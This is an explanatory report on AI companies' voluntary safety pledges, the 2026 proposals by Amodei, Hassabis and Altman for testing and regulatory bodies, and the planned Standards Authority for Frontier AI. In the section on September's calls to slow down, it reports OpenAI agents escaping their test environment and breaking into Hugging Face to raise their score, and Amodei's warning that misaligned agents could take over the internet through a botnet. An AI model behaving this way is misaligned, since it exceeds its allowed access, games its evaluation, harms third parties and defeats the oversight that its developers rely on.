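# AI company leaders' agreement on a shared regulatory body, and the record of industry pledges

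## What a pledge is, and what makes a rule binding

AI companies have published promises about safety and ethics for about ten years, mostly with no legal force. In 2026 the heads of three competing companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, each called for outsiders to test the most powerful AI models under common standards. Their companies then began to plan a joint standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work in September and traced the idea to a proposal by Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nobody yet knows whether such a body would bind its members, but some of the best evidence available is what happened to the industry's earlier promises.

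All three companies build large general-purpose models. OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. The three compete with Meta, which owns Facebook, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Nvidia mainly designs the chips on which most of these models run, but it signs many of the same documents. A frontier developer is a company that builds models at or near the most capable level of the time. The group changes over time. Inflection was among the seven companies that made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, but it no longer competes to build frontier models.

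### From principle to statute

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by a company that no law requires and no court will enforce. A regulator might still pursue a company for deceiving its customers, but the offence would be the deception, not the broken pledge. A binding rule is one that an authority can legally enforce with a penalty or an order. Companies and governments have tried or proposed the following arrangements, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

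1. A statement of principle names an aim and leaves the means open. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, under which they are to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.
2. A specific pledge commits a company to an action that someone could observe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
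3. A pledge made to a government adds a powerful audience. The July 2023 commitments to the White House, which Ee and O'Brien analyse in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, are the best-known case.
4. A private self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a body that an industry funds, and that writes and enforces rules for its own members with no government agency above it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch one without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.
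5. A supervised SRO does similar work, but a government agency oversees it and its authority rests on law. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission, is the example that the AI companies have in mind.
6. A statute with penalties puts the duty in law directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, obliges large developers to publish their safety policies, and the state's attorney general can sue those that do not.

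An SRO's rules have legal backing only if the SRO is supervised. A private SRO can expel a member or publicise its failings, and expulsion might hurt if customers or insurers came to require membership, but a company can still choose to leave. This may be why the companies did not start with a private SRO. They first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei had also suggested a stronger option, an agency like the one that regulates US aviation, with the power to halt a dangerous release, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026).

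The order is by legal force, but a promise's value also depends on other things. A sharply worded pledge from a company that fears embarrassment may change more than a loose statute that nobody enforces. California's law has already reached the stage where enforcement matters. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), treats the state's choices in implementing the act as important well beyond its borders.

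The same promise can also be more or less binding. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. In the weakest, each developer pauses voluntarily, and only public pressure pushes it to do so. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they share one auditor, and all of them pause if any participant's model fails. In the fourth, the law requires them to run the tests and to pause. The versions differ mainly in who can make a reluctant company pause.

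Public language often blurs the difference between a pledge and a binding rule. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). CBS News put "binding" and "voluntary" side by side in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. President Trump announced a task force on AI the following week (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), and it had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). In December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines for the accord's commitments. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what consequences a company would face for missing one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*,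 writes that the commitments remain voluntary. By the definitions above, Stan is right, because a deadline makes a promise easier to check but gives nobody the power to enforce it.

### Four questions to ask of any promise

The companies that signed the 2023 commitments promised to test their models for dangers, but Ee and O'Brien noticed that the text did not explicitly tie the results to the decision to release. Under that wording, a company could find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded the signers in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They found no criteria in the text for judging whether a company had done enough, so they first had to break eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators.

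A pledge's scope is the set of companies, models and uses of those models that it covers. It can include companies to which a promise barely applies. Wang and colleagues point out that the 2023 text called for stronger protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from some companies that largely do not develop models. Leaving out a relevant company is more worrying, since a pledge about the most dangerous systems is worth little if the developer of one of them has not signed.

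Sometimes only the company can check whether it has kept a pledge. Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they had published, and acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing anything about it. Outsiders can't distinguish such a company from one that broke its commitment and stayed silent. An evaluator with access to the models and staff can tell the difference, and can report it if the company allows.

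Whether a rule is binding also depends on what follows a breach. Amodei compared Anthropic's embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. This is a good reply, though Amodei had also called on governments to require the same access at other frontier companies. The dispute is over how much the arrangement is worth before any government requires that access.

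The wording of a pledge can make it hard for a critic to show that a company has broken it. Suppose a developer announces, "We will work with outside experts to test our most advanced models thoroughly before release." "Work with" could mean a single meeting, and the pledge doesn't define "thoroughly." The company decides which of its models count as most advanced and whether a preview for selected customers counts as a release. No outsider sees the tests, and nothing happens if the company skips them.

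Now suppose the developer writes this instead:

> Before anyone outside the company can use a model that beats our current best on the tests listed below, the evaluator named below will have 30 days with the finished version. It will test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon or can break into computer networks unaided. It will publish its findings, and we may remove only details that are themselves dangerous. If it finds either ability, we will not release the model until the evaluator confirms that our safeguards work. If we release the model early, we will withdraw it within 48 hours.

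The developer has now said what it will do, down to the number of days and the version of the model, and how it will respond to a bad result. Measured performance determines which models the promise covers, although the promise still leaves out any model the developer keeps for its own staff. The evaluator can check whether the developer kept the promise and can tell the public. The last sentence is the weak part, because it relies on the developer to carry it out. So this is still a pledge, though a much better one. If a legislature enacted the same text and gave an agency the power to order the withdrawal or fine the developer, it would be a binding rule, and the developer could no longer escape it by editing a web page.

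### Why companies pledge, and why few want to go first

Companies make precise promises partly for the sake of their reputation, even though such promises limit what they can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. Once a few had done so, the other companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. Amodei adds that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He runs Anthropic, and the story flatters the company, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry that competes hard for a small pool of researchers.

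Pledges can also hold off regulation or prepare for it. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the 2023 commitments would help bring about regulation or block it. By their own terms, the commitments were temporary, and the companies intended to follow them until rules on the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues see an advantage in such an arrangement because companies can try different ways of meeting an aim. They also warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking serious action when it has changed nothing. Not all developers want to keep government away. Amodei complained in June 2026 that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

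A company that already pays for careful testing has good reason to want its competitors to pay for it too. That wish may be both public-spirited and self-interested, and outsiders have trouble telling which motive matters more. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez objected to who writes the guardrails but did not dispute the need for them.

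It is also reasonable for companies to want common rules. Suppose two developers are about to finish similar models, and a month of outside testing would cost each of them a month of sales. A developer that skips the tests gets the market to itself for a month if its rival tests, and avoids giving the rival that advantage if the rival skips them too. Each therefore does better commercially by skipping the tests, even if both would prefer that both ran them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies. US companies and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

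The dilemma weakens to the extent that recruits and customers reward the careful company, and Amodei maintains that they do. In one recent case that fits his view, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, and later the same month five other companies signed the White House accord, which advocated similar steps. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than holding back a product. One leading developer has made only a conditional statement about holding back: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Lawfare, which quotes the statement, takes it as a sign of real willingness, but it is also the developer's forecast of its own conduct.

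The companies also cannot simply agree to act together. Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from jointly restricting what they sell, and a joint pause could look much like that. An earlier Lawfare article, from March 2026, describes companies' fear that even cooperation on safety would bring scrutiny from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. Amodei likewise expects some forms of coordination to need government support, so the companies may need that support even for an agreement meant to work without the government.

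### Timeline, 2016 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announce the Partnership on AI |
| January 2017 | Researchers and executives endorse the Asilomar AI Principles |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter |
| June 2018 | Google publishes its AI Principles |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
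| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies join the White House commitments |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit |
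| July 2024 | Apple joins the 2023 White House commitments |
| August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to pursue AI for weapons |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| June 2026 | Amodei publishes an essay urging governments to act faster on AI |
| July 2026 | Hassabis calls for a US body to test the most powerful models before release |
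| 28 July 2026 | Employees of leading AI companies publish the "Pacing the Frontier" statement |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slower pace of AI development |
| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body |
| 24 September 2026 | The Information reports that the three plan to launch the body without government oversight |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
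| 4 October 2026 | President Trump announces a White House task force on AI |
| November 2026 | Governments and companies sign the Paris Call |
| November 2026 | Amodei outlines principles for federal AI legislation |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord's commitments |
| Early December 2026 | AI companies sign the Dumfries House Principles |
| Early December 2026 | Congress has three bills before it that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues |

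## What Hassabis, Amodei and Altman agreed on in 2026

Amodei published an essay on AI policy in June 2026, Altman followed with an article in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, and Hassabis posted a plan for a standards body on 14 July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this the first time all three had set out the same diagnosis and similar remedies in writing. They agree that outsiders should examine the most capable models before public release, but agree much less on what should happen when a model fails.

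### Washington's improvised summer

The Trump administration had publicly resisted anything like a licensing agency for AI. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that a frontier model could threaten the security of banks and infrastructure. Axios reports that officials conceded in private that a hands-off approach was untenable. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on voluntary government access to models before release. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step.

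Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, telling Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic took both offline to comply but objected that the government's security concern did not warrant the suspension, according to the radio station WGAU. It restored Fable 5 around the start of July. By then OpenAI had agreed to offer its next models, GPT-5.6, first to government-approved partners, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

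The government was already holding back models case by case while the three executives were debating whether it should have that power. A company that has had to withdraw a product has a commercial reason to want a written procedure, apart from any concern for safety.

Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that all three executives attended a working lunch with Trump and other heads of government at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, where attendees discussed a US-led effort on global standards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was also there, had an idea for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since the SEC already oversees FINRA, that idea is closer to Hassabis's plan than to Amodei's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also each published a proposed federal framework in June.

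### Amodei's aviation regulator

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for compulsory testing of frontier models and a government able to block or reverse their release. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has similar powers over airliners. It certifies a design before the aircraft can carry passengers, and can ground the aircraft later if it proves dangerous. Anthropic had previously backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a more detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

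Under the framework that Anthropic (2026) released alongside the essay, the rules would apply only to developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would test their own models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results when they release a significantly more capable model, and publish a wider risk report at least every six months. They would also have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the company's most capable models, question the company, and publish a view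 on whether the company had judged its risks correctly.

Anthropic worries that companies would shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the good ones to developers at random. The government or a pooled industry fund could pay the evaluators, so that none depends on the developer it examines. A government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

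On blocking, Anthropic offers a menu. An agency could step in on any of four grounds:

- the company skipped a required report or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from its models, even with safeguards running.

The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to release further models until it had fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also says lawmakers could restrain the agency by making it go to court for each remedy, and could bar it from acting on its own view of the danger.

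That is looser than aviation law. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has approved the design, whereas under Anthropic's framework nobody has to approve a model before its launch. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be months old, and the agency's fourth ground concerns models "as deployed," so a company could release a dangerous model and face the agency only afterwards. Axios summarised Amodei's position as a federal power to block a release from "Day 1." That fits the essay better than the framework, where Anthropic says policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice later. Testing and reporting would still be compulsory from the start, with civil penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue.

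### Hassabis's FINRA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body similar to FINRA, a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes how FINRA polices brokerage firms, licenses securities professionals and monitors the markets for manipulation. Hassabis's body would have federal oversight, funding mostly from industry, and a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

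The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a certain level on them would count as "Frontier-class," regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer publishes the weights. The body would update the benchmarks as models improve. Models below that level, including those from startups or universities, would be exempt.

The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security is involved. It would also look for deception and attempts to get around safety controls. At first it would consult the developers when designing the tests. A developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them. Hassabis wants the body to build up enough skill to write its own secret tests.

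Developers would begin by sharing models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release." Once the testing had proved effective, "formalisation could quickly follow," and a frontier model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that the body should be running within months, ideally before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

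Hassabis describes the step from voluntary to compulsory testing in two sentences. He doesn't say who would decide that the testing works or how long the voluntary period could last. Congress or an agency with existing authority would have to make the testing compulsory, because a private body has no power to keep a product out of the US market. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model on a Monday, release it that Thursday and still meet the terms of the voluntary stage.

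The plan would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough. Neither of the other two plans included this that summer. Hassabis again does not say who would decide on a slowdown.

### Altman's international forum

In the *Financial Times*, Altman called for a US-led international forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others, SiliconANGLE reports. The forum would set accepted standards, analyse models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules." Altman also wanted it to act as a check on AI companies, to counter "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing."

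Altman named three precedents: global aviation safety rules, international financial standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Countries accept the inspections partly because cooperating gives them access to nuclear technology. The agency cannot punish a country that cheats, but it can report the case to the UN Security Council.

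Altman's forum rests on a similar bargain, with access to AI as the reward. That gives a country without a leading AI company a strong reason to join, but it does less to restrain OpenAI or Google, which already own the models. Restraining them would take the threat of exclusion from markets, which Axios lists as part of Altman's leverage and which governments would have to carry out. SiliconANGLE adds that outsiders see little of what happens when a company trains a model in a data centre, whereas inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant. Neither outlet reports a funding plan, a testing schedule or a threshold for which models would be covered.

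It is also unclear who would belong. In May, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, backed a US-led body that would include China, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). After the G7 lunch where Altman suggested the forum, Lehane described it to reporters as a space for "the different democratic countries," Semafor reports. A forum of democracies could set standards sooner, but it would exclude China, the country whose progress American officials most often cite as the reason not to slow down.

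Two responses that week accepted the offer with conditions. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept it only if they and civil society helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable. The computer scientist Wendy Hall thought Altman's forum was better than leaving every country to improvise, but she called for an international agency, arguing that AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states.

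OpenAI set out its plan for the United States itself in its June framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework developed preemption, the replacement of state laws by a federal one, far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds and the institutions that would do the assessing. Much of the unfinished work would fall to policymakers. If Congress enacted preemption first, the state rules would end before their replacement could function.

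### Where the proposals meet and where they part

| Point | Amodei and Anthropic | Hassabis | Altman | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | By independent evaluators or a government agency | By the standards body, with federal agencies | Expert analysis through the forum | Yes |
| One standards body | A federal agency, perhaps with several private evaluators under it | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | An international forum | On common standards, but not on the kind of body |
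| US leadership | US law, then a coalition of democracies | A US body, then shared international standards | A US-led forum | Yes |
| Which models | Those of large developers, by computing power and money | Any that score high enough on benchmarks | Frontier models, no threshold reported | On a narrow class, but not on where it begins |
| When | Regular reviews, with a risk report every six months | Up to 30 days before release | No schedule reported | No |
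| Who pays | Government or a pooled industry fund | Mostly industry | No plan reported | Partly |
| Who can stop a release | A government agency, perhaps through the courts | The body, once passing its test becomes a condition of the US market | Members, by withholding access to models and markets | No |
| At the start | Compulsory, perhaps with light enforcement | Voluntary | Open to those who choose to take part | No |

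All three want to regulate a small class of very capable models and leave the rest alone, but they could disagree about which models belong in it. Suppose a startup that earns $200 million a year and spends $300 million on research trains a model as good as OpenAI's best. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover the model, but Anthropic's thresholds would not, however dangerous it was. Anthropic concedes that training costs may fall and that a threshold based on ability may eventually make more sense. The advantage of its own thresholds is that a regulator can check them from company records, whereas benchmarks require someone to test the model first.

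The largest disagreement is over whether government should have the power to block a release from the outset. Hassabis would wait, because he thinks no test should be compulsory until it works. Anthropic agrees that testing is not ready, writing that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist," and also worries that officials might use a blocking power to show favouritism. The argument against waiting is that a dangerous model may appear during the voluntary period, and the developer most likely to build one carelessly is also the most likely not to take part. Amodei wrote that biological risks might soon follow the hacking risks already apparent. If he is right, even a one-year voluntary period would be risky.

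The two plans may be closer than the comparison between the FAA and FINRA implies, because each could start gently and become stricter. The important difference is that Hassabis's body could begin work with no new law, while Amodei's plan binds no one until a legislature acts. That makes Hassabis's body much easier to start, but it also makes it easy for everyone to remain at the voluntary stage.

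The companies also disagree about whether federal law should override state laws, which make up most of the country's binding AI rules. OpenAI put preemption near the front of its plan. Anthropic's framework would have Congress override state laws only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes, and only on the matters that regime covers. Amodei repeated the point in November, saying that federal law should mainly be a floor and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This disagreement matters at least as much as the choice between aviation and finance as a model, because a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would leave developers with fewer duties than before.

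### What the praise committed anyone to

Altman, Microsoft head Satya Nadella and Elon Musk, who seldom compliment one another, all praised Hassabis's plan. So did Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of the payments company Block, and several investors, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent" and wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards "to feed into policy."

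Hassabis told Axios that the other leaders agreed "at a high level," which is probably accurate, but none of these statements was binding. A company can fully endorse Clark's sentence about testing and standards and still release a model that fails the tests. Clark could also praise a voluntary start a month after Anthropic had asked for compulsory testing, because neither plan yet imposed any obligations. Hassabis did not promise in his essay that Google DeepMind would give its next model to an outside tester.

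Ten days after Hassabis's post, Jensen Huang of Nvidia rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open models, whose weights anyone can download (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). The letter is consistent with Hassabis's position that open models should be tested too. But no regulator can reverse the release of a model's weights, so a company that supports open models has more reason than most to say whether it would let a regulator block a release. On 27 July Amodei again called for "mandatory safety testing."

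Others in the industry opposed the move toward regulation. The investor David Sacks derided Amodei's proposal as a "DMV for AI," after the state offices that license American drivers, and Amodei replied that Silicon Valley's libertarians tend to see all regulation as a brake on technology, according to Fortune (2026). Critics also feared regulatory capture, since the largest companies can best afford a complicated approval process. In early September, Altman told Axios that he expected Congress to establish a "basic framework" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

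### September's calls to slow down

Through June and most of July, the executives mainly discussed which models to test and how. An accident at OpenAI broadened the discussion to the pace of AI development. During a cybersecurity test in July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher. OpenAI paused some of its training. Altman said on a podcast that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, Axios reported. Employees of the leading companies petitioned the US government that month to support tools for pacing AI. Amodei signed the petition but Altman did not, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*.

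By September the statements had become stronger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

On 12 September Amodei proposed that companies improve their models more slowly. The first reason he gave was that AI was now doing so much of the work of building its successors that progress had sped up sharply since the summer, and might become too fast for anyone to understand the results. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network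 of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Under the proposal, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two would now be useful. This reasonably answers the common objection that nobody would know what to do with the time gained by slowing down, but only if companies move people and computing power to safety work.

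Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably within days, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Altman called Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators employee-like access a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a figure for how much it would slow down.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, lists the obstacles. The companies compete with one another and with China. They also want profits, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been heading for very large share offerings. President Trump was also pushing back. A few days before Amodei's essay, Bessent had stated the administration's view: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

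The AP also observed that the companies could in theory slow down whenever they chose. OpenAI said it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety work, which is a real sacrifice if it was otherwise ready. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was still preparing its own offering, on the promise of a $30 trillion market, and took this as a sign that Amodei was not worried enough to delay it. Delaying a share sale would not by itself slow research, but a company that has just sold shares on the basis of its growth will find it harder to tell its new owners that it means to grow more slowly.

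Amodei said an agreement with China could come in degrees. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival governments to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing to limit how fast AI improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep enough to deter an attack. The comparison is weakest on verification, because satellites could count missile silos, but nobody can yet count improvements to an algorithm from outside.

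Amodei and Altman also disagreed about what their companies could do immediately. Amodei was counting on government support for some kinds of coordination. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) went further and called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Companies can each admit evaluators or delay a model without an exemption, so whether they need one matters mainly for a joint limit on speed.

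In November Amodei included the slowdown in an outline of legislation for Congress. The outline calls for risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and rules on the pace of frontier development generally. The June proposal would have let a company build models as fast as it liked, provided it had each of them assessed and kept the risks in check.

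## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and its financial model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a joint standards body when Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* on 13 September. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They are modelling it on FINRA, but it would not have a government agency behind its rules, as FINRA does.

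### How the government dropped out

The early plans included the government. Google's June framework proposed a FINRA-like body called a "FARO." Bloomberg reported that by July Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing Bessent's plan for a regulator under the SEC. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, recounts both steps in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). The July article also works out in unusual detail the design of a supervised self-regulatory organization for AI, which he had proposed in April.

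The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan reports that the order did not win enough support inside the administration. Li (李), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest retelling of The Information's story, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since their opposition may have influenced officials.

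Li adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. If that is right, it is a little unfair to accuse the companies of dodging oversight, because they had asked for a supervised body, although one designed to suit them.

### What the companies have in mind

The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also spell out what developers must do to meet the voluntary commitments they have already made. This could be its most useful job. Wang and colleagues had to invent their own criteria to grade the 2023 White House commitments, and a standards body could set such criteria in advance.

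The working group has not decided whether the body should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Li writes that some members doubt CAISI has the resources for increasingly complicated tests and want to add their own, but nobody has settled how CAISI and the new body would divide the work.

Stan notes that nobody has set out the body's enforcement powers either. According to Li, the founders want it to be better able to enforce standards than the Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry group. The main thing missing from the plan is how it would do so.

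The working group has discussed some prominent candidates to lead the authority, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and investor David Friedberg. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that the companies have approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Li cautions that the group has not formally contacted everyone on its list.

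Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well, but Christiano's board seat ties him to one of the companies the body would assess, and the body will need a rule about such ties.

OpenAI has confirmed only the joint work and its origin in Hassabis's proposal. The name, the launch date, the functions, the candidates and the decision to proceed without the government all come from people The Information did not name. Stan, who repeated the story for The Next Web, says the site had not verified it. By early December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members.

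### How FINRA came to bind brokers

FINRA's power grew over about half a century. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC but left the stock exchanges largely to police themselves. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes William O. Douglas, an SEC chairman in the 1930s, as saying the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hope never to use it. According to the article, the Maloney Act extended this self-policing in 1938 to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became FINRA.

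Congress did not generally require brokers to join such a body until 1983, 45 years after the Maloney Act, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy. But the act gave brokers a strong reason to join by letting the association bar its members from giving outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. A broker who stayed out had to pay the same prices as the public.

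The government's role also grew. By 1975, Congress had seen enough gaps in the industry's self-policing to give the SEC much more authority. It could now review more of the private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions, change the rules, and enforce federal law directly. Frazier describes this as a shift from holding power in reserve to being directly involved.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how the system works now:

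1. A brokerage firm joins FINRA before it trades securities, because it has no other way to register. Its individual brokers register too.
2. FINRA drafts a rule on, say, how firms must supervise their staff. A minor rule takes effect when FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision first goes through public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months.
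3. FINRA's examiners inspect firms and investigate suspected violations.
4. If a firm has broken a rule, FINRA can fine it, make it repay customers, suspend it, or bar it permanently.
5. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

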